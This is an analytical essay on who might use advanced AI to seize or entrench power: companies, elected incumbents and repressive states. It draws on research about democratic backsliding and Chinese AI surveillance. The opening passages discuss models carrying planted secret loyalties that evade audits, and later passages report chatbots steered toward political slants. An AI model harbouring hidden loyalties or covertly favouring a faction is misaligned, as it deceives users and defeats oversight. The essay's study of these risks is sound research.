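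Methods for detecting secret loyalties in AI models are not yet good enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested auditing methods on small models and found that detection was low overall, though better when the auditors knew whom the model was meant to favour. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) see some hope in this, because a loyalty always has a beneficiary and defenders can look for favouritism towards particular people. A model built by a big AI company has few plausible beneficiaries for them to check.

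Researchers have also begun to measure how well auditing works. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an automated auditor credit only for identifying the hidden behaviour it was sent to find, not for a vague remark that the model seems biased. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings (quoted in Axios, *AI creators race to understand their creations*, 2026). He was writing about alignment auditing in general, but an auditor who cannot tell what a model is really trying to do will probably also struggle to tell whom it serves.

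For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about the future than to suspect current models. Researchers have shown that tests can miss a loyalty that the researchers themselves planted in a small model. It would be much harder to hide one from a large company's staff and then, as Davidson pointed out, get it through military review and into weapons.

### What stands in a company's way

A company has no army, police force or courts. Its data centres stand at known addresses and depend on a public electricity supply, and its executives can go to prison. A government can overrule it or replace it with a competitor. The Pentagon did the latter in early 2026, when it stopped using Claude. Within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. A company with moderately better AI would almost certainly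 lose to a state that knows what is happening and is willing to act.

Renting chips is a further weakness for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from one competitor, Google, and has rented a large data centre from another, Musk's company. The owner of rented machines can't necessarily see what they are computing, but it can switch them off. Google is in a stronger position because it owns its chips and also builds frontier models.

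Employees are another check on these companies, and some spoke out in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. After the leaks to Axios in November, a congressman called for the employees to testify, and a senator said it was indefensible to delay action until the following year. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price that morning, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

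These employees were warning about risks that their companies discuss openly. A plot to seize power would involve fewer people, chosen for their discretion. The check also depends on the company still needing staff. When an engineer resigns from a company that relies on engineers, the company loses their work, and they can tell others what it is doing. If AI systems do the engineering, there may be no employees left who know anything worth reporting.

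Competitors face similar limits when they act as watchdogs. They can test a rival's public model within hours of its release, but not one the rival never releases. They may also know too little about each other to notice a sudden lead until it is large.

Amodei wants companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. His example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. The trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The idea is sensible, but he offers no evidence that the trust could stop him if he were determined to defy it.

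### Influence without a coup

Most of these obstacles make it harder to gain power illegally. But a company could gain a great deal of power legally, by becoming rich, advising governments and shaping what people read. Hadshar describes a United States that still holds elections, but where small party groups choose the candidates with help from AI systems biased towards the companies that run those systems. Voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She would be much less concerned if AI stopped improving now, and would then expect companies to have the sort of influence that big companies have had before.

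The CFR survey suggests that many foreign policy experts expect at least the milder version. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, Brandt and Segal report that almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Respondents' main concerns included regulatory capture, where companies come to control the bodies that are supposed to regulate them. In the full results, however, the 70% figure refers to which non-state actors will gain the most political leverage from AI. A company could easily gain more than other companies, charities and armed groups and remain much weaker than a government.

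The clearest recent example of an owner using a chatbot for political influence is Grok, which Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs on his social network X. The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok from different dates in 2025, using xAI's standing instructions from each date. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in June Musk complained about an answer that called right-wing violence deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and that version linked the left with more violent incidents when the newspaper tested it. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So the slant came from xAI's editorial choices, which it could make by changing a few sentences in the instructions.

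xAI had much less control over the results. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's analysis, which found that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, but those to about a third had moved left. Earlier that month Grok had praised Hitler, and xAI had apologised and temporarily withdrawn the instruction. In May an employee acting without anyone else's approval had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Users saw the worst outputs straight away and could easily object to them. A more capable model might manage subtler steering, which would be harder to notice.

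A model's political slant is weaker evidence about its developer when nobody can trace it to an order. Kwon and colleagues note that a deployed frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but a model could pick up such a habit without anyone intending it. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 American election races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question.

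The researchers then repeated 30 of the races without internet search. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, while Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican lean therefore seems to come mostly from what it searches for and reads. But every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could not see, so they could not rule out an instruction. Nothing in the results suggests that anyone at OpenAI ordered its model to favour Democrats. But a company that wanted to influence an election would already have the means, and might not have to act as conspicuously as Musk did.

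### Companies that have acted like states

The East India Company is the strongest precedent for a company that had an army. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it became the dominant power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and governed much of the subcontinent. Its lack of legitimacy did not prevent this, because it got its authority from a distant British government and a Mughal government too weak to refuse.

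The East India Company bought influence in Britain and had many friends in Parliament, but it never came close to ruling there. This suggests that a modern AI company might be more dangerous to weak states that depend on its systems than to its home country. The East India Company also depended on human soldiers, who could mutiny. An automated army would have removed that risk. A mutiny among the company's soldiers set off the rebellion of 1857, and the Crown took over the government of India the following year.

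The American trusts of the Gilded Age had great wealth but only small private forces. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of the country's oil refining around 1880, and large corporations bought influence with the state legislators who at that time chose US senators. When Carnegie Steel sent about 300 armed Pinkerton agents against strikers at Homestead in 1892, the strikers forced them to surrender, and the company needed the state militia to secure the plant. This roughly fits Amodei's January argument that companies lack a state's powers, but it also shows how a company can get the use of those powers without seizing them.

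In both cases the state eventually won, but slowly. Parliament passed its first major act to regulate the East India Company's rule in 1773, 85 years before it ended that rule. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. If an AI company's research had begun to accelerate itself, a government might not have that much time. Governments can move faster when they see a reason to, as the American government did in June 2026 when it issued an order against Anthropic's models. But Anthropic had announced those models and was selling them, and officials would have had no such prompt to act against a model that only a few executives knew about.

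## Does holding political power make an actor the most dangerous?

A company's chief executive who wanted to take over a state would have to acquire an army and a police force, or find a way around them. A president or prime minister already commands both, and often chooses the judges too. The danger is more obvious in an autocracy, where the ruler has few limits left to remove, than in a democracy, where leaders hold a great deal of power on condition that courts, legislators and voters can take it away.

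### What an incumbent could do with AI

A leader in office can ask openly for AI loyalty that a company would have to hide. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI systems will take over much of the executive branch's work. The systems prioritize the president's directives and only minimally check whether orders are legal. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the plan. Using AI to replace people who could refuse orders would matter most in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

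Training government systems to put the law above the leader is hard because somebody has to decide in advance what a system should do when the president calls an order legal and a court disagrees, or when the system lacks the facts to judge. The problem does not currently arise with military AI, because it follows instructions and a human operator is responsible for keeping within the law. Without the operator, the system would have to use its own judgement, and Forethought thinks people may be reluctant to rely on that. A leader could also use AI to draft legal justifications that the system would accept.

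AI that obeys the law would also do little to stop a leader who changes the law. An AI civil service that refused every illegal order might stop a coup, but it would probably have carried out much of what Viktor Orbán's government did to Hungary's institutions.

The armed forces are a clear example. Tom Davidson told Filan that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law, and that Donald Trump ran into friction with them when he wanted help deterring protests. Davidson thought it might be completely legal today to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. If 10% of the force obeyed a plotter during a constitutional crisis and the other 90% did nothing, he could take power before anyone stopped him. So a rule that machines should stand down whenever it is unclear who is legally in charge could help the plotter, even though it sounds prudent.

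In June 2026 Amodei proposed making fully autonomous weapons subject to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, possibly through an off switch controlled by judges or a legal panel. He also wants to ban their domestic use, including by the police. The ban looks more robust than the switch, because a leader who has already chosen the judges also controls the switch, while the public could see a breach of the ban, such as an armed drone patrolling a street.

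Military plotters have often seized radio stations to persuade other officers that they have already won, and an AI adviser that most officers consult could serve the same purpose. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into such a system and make it tell the whole military that the coup has broad support. The plotters would still have to run the country afterwards, and Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. AI could eventually do the work of people who refused to cooperate. Until then, a general in a mature democracy is in a weaker position than an elected leader, because the general's first move is already a crime, while the leader's may be legal.

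### A takeover, step by step

The sequence below combines Forethought's scenario of an executive coup with political scientists' findings about real ones. The country and its leader are fictional.

1. The leader wins a fair election in a bitterly divided country. Voters can stop him here, and at every later election that is still fair. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, measured how willing they are to do it. He and his colleagues asked representative samples in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States to choose between two invented candidates, some of whom, at random, supported an undemocratic measure. Such a measure cost a candidate up to 35% in vote share, but less when voters would have had to abandon their own party or policies to punish it.
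2. His party wins the legislature and votes to extend his powers. Legislators can refuse, and Svolik finds that leaders usually need their help to abolish term limits or subordinate the courts. *Backsliding* (2021), a book by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, adds that taking small steps divides the opposition.
3. He fills the courts, the prosecution service and the electoral commission with loyalists. Judges can strike down the changes while most of them are still independent. Afterwards, an AI system that obeys the courts obeys his judges.
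4. He replaces officials with AI systems that answer to his office. The legislature can refuse to pay for them, courts can insist on rules about whom they serve, and the supplier can hold him to terms of service that he can't alter on his own. Officials can resign in protest, but that only empties their desks sooner.
5. He uses the systems against his opponents, watching the whole population and prosecuting critics for offences that he ignores in his supporters. Independent judges and journalists can still expose this. In the past he would have run out of investigators.
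6. He declares an emergency, perhaps after a cyberattack that he staged himself. Officers and police can refuse to close the legislature or clear the streets, unless machines now do that work.
7. He dissolves the legislature, or keeps it and holds elections that he can't lose. Only mass protest, strikes and his own inner circle can still stop him, and automation weakens all of them.

South Korea shows how much can depend on the people who receive the orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol skipped most of these steps, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. The court gave part of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Engineers could design a robot to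 obey such an order or to refuse it, but a defence ministry seems unlikely to buy one that would obey half-heartedly.

### How democracies break down

Yoon failed, but elected leaders now do more damage to democracies than soldiers do. Between 1973 and 2018, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, downgraded countries from Free or Partly Free 197 times, and Svolik sorted these downgrades by cause. He found 88 executive takeovers, in which an elected incumbent subverts democracy, and 46 military coups. Most of the others involved civil conflict, political instability or further tightening by unelected governments. From the 2000s onwards, executive takeovers made up four in five democratic breakdowns.

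These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how likely a given democracy is to fail. An earlier article by Svolik, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), comes closer by looking for a point in a democracy's life after which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. Svolik found such a point for military coups but not for takeovers by incumbents, so age protects a democracy much less from its elected leaders than from its military.

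Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, write that Nancy Bermeo was among the first political scientists to notice that coups were declining while backsliding rose. Bermeo calls the newer pattern executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their office one at a time, usually by legal means. Rau and Stokes count about two dozen countries where democracy has eroded since the turn of the century. According to Stokes (2026), the usual methods include censoring the press, appointing loyal judges, dismissing professional civil servants and turning independent agencies into tools of the executive. AI could do the work of the staff that much of this requires.

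Counting coups would miss most of the danger from heads of state. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's dataset, which they keep up to date, contains nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. It covers only attempts to remove the sitting leader, so a president who abolishes the limits on his own office does not appear in it. Coups still happen, and Democracy Without Borders notes military takeovers in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in 2025, but neither country builds advanced AI, nor do most countries where coups are common.

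*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures the decline more directly. It comes from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that collects ratings of political institutions from thousands of experts. The report found 44 countries becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are. That 54% failure rate may overstate the future risk, because countries that recover leave the list, as South Korea and Mauritius did, while those that break down can stay on it for years. It may also understate the risk, because eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only this year or last and could still break down. The longer record is more encouraging, since about 70% of the episodes of decline in the current worldwide wave have reversed, often around the end of the first electoral cycle.

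One elected leader is usually responsible for democratic decline, though a ruling party or a legislature can do similar damage. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and some scholars blame the legislature. In Mexico, a single party holds the presidency and a legislative majority, and it has introduced elections for judges. A party in that position has much of what an autocrat needs, but its legislators would also lose influence if the government came to run on AI that obeyed only the president.

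The United States matters most to this question because it leads in AI. Nord and colleagues' score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, the lowest level in more than a century, and their score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. By their measure, American democracy declined as much in about a year as Hungary's did in over four years under Orbán, or India's in about a decade under Modi. This decline did not require AI. Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

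The Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) index shows a much smaller change than V-Dem's. Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration* reports that the American score fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. V-Dem's emphasis on checks and balances may explain part of the gap. Worldwide, EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that scores stabilised after eight years of decline. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that some scholars doubt how reliable measures of backsliding are in general. Still, both indices show a decline in the United States. A Congress that rarely investigates the president is unlikely to scrutinise whom the government's AI obeys.

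### If rulers needed fewer people

All these figures come from a time when rulers depended on soldiers, officials and allies. The rarity of coups in mature democracies is the least reliable guide to the future, because it is largely due to soldiers staying loyal to the constitution. AI may make less difference at the start of executive takeovers, since leaders have managed those with human helpers and often with genuine popularity. Svolik cites research that put real support for Vladimir Putin at around 80% in early 2015, after allowing for people who were afraid to say otherwise.

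AI may make more difference after the takeover. In his 2012 book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Another 62 fell to popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy, and the other 36 to assassination or foreign intervention.

Suppose AI made coups by insiders impossible and changed nothing else. Dictators would then last about three times as long on average before an unconstitutional removal. If AI also ended uprisings and public pressure, only the 36 removals by assassins and foreigners would be left, and the average would be more than eight times its original length. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that each cause carries a constant risk and ignores leaders who retire or die naturally. But it suggests that AI could do more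 to keep autocrats in power than to create them. The reversals that Nord and colleagues count would probably become rarer too, since they depend on elections, courts and protests that still have some force.

A ruler who replaced the inner circle with AI would not be entirely safe, because people would still have to maintain the systems. They could become the new insiders, at least until AI did that job too.

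### A forecast for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, "superforecasters" with unusually good forecasting records, and the general public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian on the EIU's index by 2040. China and Russia already do. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay roughly the same.

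The institute also asked for forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that four or more of the ten would be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that five or more would be. The institute presents the 25% as the chance that two of the eight democracies on the list will become authoritarian. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

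If all eight countries faced the same independent risk, a 25% chance of losing at least two would imply a risk of about 12% for each. The chance of losing three or more would then be about 6%, close to the experts' figure. The actual risks differ between countries and would probably rise together.

According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), a country counts as authoritarian only if it scores below 4 out of 10, and those between 4 and 6 are "hybrid regimes". The United States, now at 7.65, could lose more than three points and still not count as authoritarian. The experts were therefore forecasting something much worse than the backsliding of 2025. A country's classification also depends on the index used, since V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy.

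It is hard to tell how much of the 25% comes from AI, because the institute's summary compares a median forecast of about two authoritarian states with the upper end of the forecasts for rapid progress. A fair comparison would need the chance of four or more without assuming rapid progress, and the summary does not give that figure. The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

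The 25% also applies only if progress is rapid, and in 2025 few experts expected that. The institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that this is not a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its wording.

The panel may also expect too little from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

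Another limit is that the experts may not know much about how democracies fail. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute recruits people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult about AI's capabilities and effects. The 25% is best read as a sign that informed people take the danger seriously.

### Surveillance by elected governments

Democratic governments already use AI to watch people, including in American immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE agents also carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which checks a photograph of someone's face against government databases. Illinois and Chicago challenged its use in a lawsuit in January 2026. According to news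 reports in March 2025, the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas.

Enforcing immigration law is an ordinary task of government, and voters had elected a president who promised more of it. The visa programme is more troubling because it screened people for their opinions. Nord and colleagues also describe a presidential memorandum of September 2025 that authorises agencies to target people and organisations for "anti-American", "anti-Christian" or "anti-capitalist" views. They give no evidence that agencies have used AI to do this. But a system that can sort through millions of migrants would need little redesign to sort citizens by political opinion.

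British police scan passing crowds from vans and compare the faces with a watchlist. London's force credits the method with nearly 1,000 arrests in the year to September 2025, and in January 2026 the government announced plans for 50 vans. Hungary went further in 2025, passing a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not punish participants. Software can cheaply identify a crowd of that size, but Orbán's government apparently wanted to avoid the political damage of fining everyone in it.

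American law does little to prevent the government from using purchased data for surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from the phone company. Some agencies have argued that they can still buy similar records from data brokers. Amodei wants to close this loophole, which predates AI, arguing that AI makes mass analysis of such data far more revealing. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but it died in the Senate.

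The law also gives people little protection for what they do in public, on the reasoning that any passer-by could have seen it. That made sense when the police could follow only a few people at once. A court would struggle to stop a government from using AI to combine such observations into a profile of every citizen, because collecting each piece of information may be legal.

### Legitimate needs and stronger checks

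Governments have good reasons to want some of these systems. Amodei calls the state's interest in protecting its population legitimate and often existential, and he accepts a case for fully autonomous weapons against foreign attacks such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A democracy that refused to build them could lose a war to an autocracy that had them. But this doesn't justify letting one person command them alone.

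Elected governments also face more checks than other powerful actors, and in the United States those checks still work to some extent. Nord and colleagues cite more than 600 lawsuits against the Trump administration. Four federal judges ruled against its orders targeting law firms that had represented the president's opponents, and courts blocked many provisions of an order that would have changed how states run elections. When the Justice Department demanded voter lists from nearly every state, 24 refused and it had to sue them. About seven million people joined protests on one day in October 2025.

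*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot index that supports this reply, ranking liberal democracies as the countries least exposed to AI-driven backsliding. However, the index is designed to penalise authoritarian states more heavily than democracies for the same level of AI, so the result partly reflects that assumption.

GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* argues that AI is especially dangerous in the hands of governments, because politicians can suspend basic liberties in an emergency and exempt themselves from laws that bind everyone else. It is an opinion piece with little evidence, but its legal point is sound, since no company can declare martial law.

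Checks on a government can also weaken faster than it replaces its equipment. On Nord and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4, congressional oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. A surveillance system or drone fleet that a government buys under close supervision will still be there if the supervision lapses, and the next leader will inherit it.

AI could weaken the checks even if nobody attacked them, because a court or legislative committee with mediocre AI would struggle to scrutinise an executive with the best. Amodei proposes that anyone facing hostile action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, including with legislatures, and having several independent companies supply military AI. These measures would help legislators and judges who wanted to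 resist, but they would do much less against a leader whose party controls the legislature and supports him. By Svolik's account, most successful takeovers have had that kind of support.

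## Does a record of repression predict how a regime will use AI?

A leader who faces no checks could turn AI against the population, but may not be willing to. Amodei treats a history of repression as a sign of that willingness. Over decades of research, political scientists have found that governments that repress people one year usually do so again the next. That research covers repression carried out by human police and soldiers. The evidence about AI comes mostly from China, where police have been buying facial recognition since the early 2010s.

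### How researchers measure repression

The Political Terror Scale rates state violence in most countries each year, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The latest release, Political Terror Scale (2025), covers 1976 to 2024. According to its *Documentation*, a country at level 1 has a secure rule of law and does not imprison people for their views. At level 3 political imprisonment is extensive, and at level 5 terror has spread to the whole population. Coders separately score the annual reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. They must ignore anything else they know about the country, and choose the lower level when unsure between two levels. They also pay attention to adjectives. For example, they treat "widespread" torture as worse than "reports" of torture, and "systematic" torture as worse than both.

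The Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* stresses that these scores rate reports, not countries. A score of 1 means only that the monitors reported no abuse. Monitors can also disagree about the same events. Between 2023 and 2024, the score based on the State Department's report improved from 4 to 3 for Israel and from 5 to 4 for Israeli conduct in the Occupied Territories. None of the corresponding scores based on Amnesty and Human Rights Watch reports improved. The Trump administration published much shorter State Department reports than usual for 2024, which may explain the difference.

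Monitors have also become stricter. Judging by the raw scores, governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as in the late 1970s, although many more countries had become democracies. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for example, at first concentrated on political prisoners. State agents in Guatemala were making opponents disappear in the 1960s, but Amnesty did not document this until 1976.

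Fariss corrects for this by treating a country's true respect for human rights as a hidden quantity, θ, which every dataset measures imperfectly. The chance that a dataset puts a country in a given category or a worse one is F(α − βθ), where α is the threshold between categories, β is how closely the dataset tracks θ, and F is an S-shaped curve that converts the result into a probability. Earlier models kept α the same in every year. Fariss lets it change over time for scores based on annual reports, but keeps it fixed for lists of genocides and mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. With these lists as a fixed reference, the estimates show that respect for human rights has improved. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, checked whether the people who score the reports had also become stricter, and concluded that the bias comes from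 the reports.

Monitors' growing strictness matters less when comparing governments in the same year, as long as they are equally strict with all of them. Unequal access is a bigger problem for these comparisons, because monitors can interview victims and attend trials in an open country but see much less of what happens in a closed one.

The scale is also narrower than most people's idea of repression. According to the Political Terror Scale's *PTS Codebook*, it covers violations of physical integrity, such as torture, beatings and killings. Censorship and surveillance don't count. But it includes violence by state agents for any purpose, so a country whose police beat people for bribes can score badly without any political repression. V-Dem's expert ratings are broader, covering party bans and the repression of civil society organisations as well as political killings and torture.

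Repression that works by deterrence is hard to detect with any of these methods. If everyone expects cameras to identify protesters, few people protest, so the police use less violence and the regime's score for physical violence improves. East Germany moved some way in this direction. Between the early 1970s and 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, roughly doubled its full-time staff to about 91,000, while relying less on open arrests and more on secretly wrecking its targets' careers and friendships. With AI surveillance, a better score could mean either that a regime has relaxed or that its control is nearly complete.

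### What predicts repression

The best single predictor of how much a government represses people is how much it did so the year before. Steven Poe and Neal Tate showed this in 1994 with data on 153 countries in the 1980s, and later researchers routinely include the previous year's score in their models. Governments also tend to answer dissent with coercion, which *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* describes as one of the most consistent findings in the field. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* examined 137 countries between 1976 and 1996. It found that democracies generally killed fewer people and imposed fewer political restrictions, while democratizing countries tended to do more of both, especially the restrictions.

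Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones compared rival explanations in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (2014). Most earlier researchers had asked whether a factor had a statistically significant link with repression, but a factor can have such a link and still be almost useless for prediction. Hill and Jones therefore fitted their models to one part of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. They also used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to measure how much less accurate the predictions became when a factor's values were scrambled. Few of the usual explanations improved the predictions much. The exceptions were civil war, some features of the legal system (such as independent courts), and some economic and demographic factors (such as a large share of young people).

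Democratic institutions predicted some kinds of repression much better than others. Hill and Jones attribute this to overlap between the concepts, since a government that locks up its opponents scores lower on both democracy and human rights. Amodei's list has the same weakness, because he counts autocracy and a history of repression as separate reasons to fear the CCP when they rest partly on the same evidence.

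Past repression probably predicts future repression in large part because both have causes that change slowly, such as weak courts or a long civil war. When those causes change, a government's record becomes a less reliable guide. The United States' record, for example, still counts in its favor, but it was built up under stronger checks than Congress has lately applied. Advanced AI could change the causes everywhere at once, because it would alter both the threats a government faces and the number of people it needs to carry out repression.

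### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study of AI and repression is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which covers Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. It examines whether unrest leads the police to buy the technology, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the sales make Chinese AI companies more innovative.

They combined three kinds of data. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database that extracts events from news reports. From nearly three million government contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. They used software registrations to see what the firms later produced.

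Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. Simply comparing places with and without unrest would mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases of facial recognition for security rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

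They also checked the result using the weather, because thunder or heavy rain can decide whether discontent becomes a protest that day but has no obvious direct connection with the police's technology budget. An algorithm chose among 18 weather variables and their combinations, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method includes a random step, and when they repeated it 100 times, the median estimate was 0.24. The lower figure is safer to use, and it still supports the conclusion that unrest causes purchases.

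Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after acquiring facial recognition, departments were hiring fewer officers and assigning a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrol. This is early, small-scale evidence for the argument that AI will reduce rulers' need for human cooperation, because the departments now need fewer patrol officers, who can look away when a neighbour joins a protest.

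It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures in weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. In a prefecture with an average stock of security AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. A comparable increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut the weather's effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise.

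Two further tests support the result. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not reduce unrest, so the explanation is probably not that well-run places buy more technology. Past unrest by itself also did not change how a place responded to the weather. Censorship could still bias the result, since a local government with more surveillance might also keep more protests out of the news. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. That is some evidence against this bias, but the comparison would not detect censorship that affected all three equally.

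The firms gained as well. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out. Their classification of software by customer was only 72% accurate, which makes the commercial share uncertain but does not affect the overall increase.

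The sales may help because police data is useful for training other products. Repression can then lead to innovation, which makes repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues call this an "AI-tocracy". They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression. They also note that American military research has produced commercial inventions, including the internet, so democracies can get this kind of benefit too.

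The study shows that a repressive government bought AI when it felt threatened and that the purchases seem to have worked. But it compares places and periods within one country, under one ruling party, so it cannot show that a government with a better record would have behaved differently.

### Xinjiang's police platform

In Xinjiang, the Chinese government used much cruder software for far harsher repression. Police there rely on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform. Officials recorded details as small as a person's height and the colour of their car. The platform flagged people for using too much electricity, avoiding their front door or having one of 51 internet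 tools on their phone, including WhatsApp, and sent officials to investigate them.

Many of these checks were simple if-then rules. If somebody was driving a car registered to another person, for instance, the app told officials to find out why. But according to a leaked official bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

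Xinjiang supports Amodei's use of a government's record, because the willingness to intern people for lawful behaviour mattered more than the quality of the software. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs advertised there in the year to mid-2017. The technology in Xinjiang supplemented a huge increase in staff, whereas the *AI-tocracy* results suggest that elsewhere in China it has begun to replace some security staff. A government with advanced AI could attempt repression on the scale of Xinjiang without hiring so many people.

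### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

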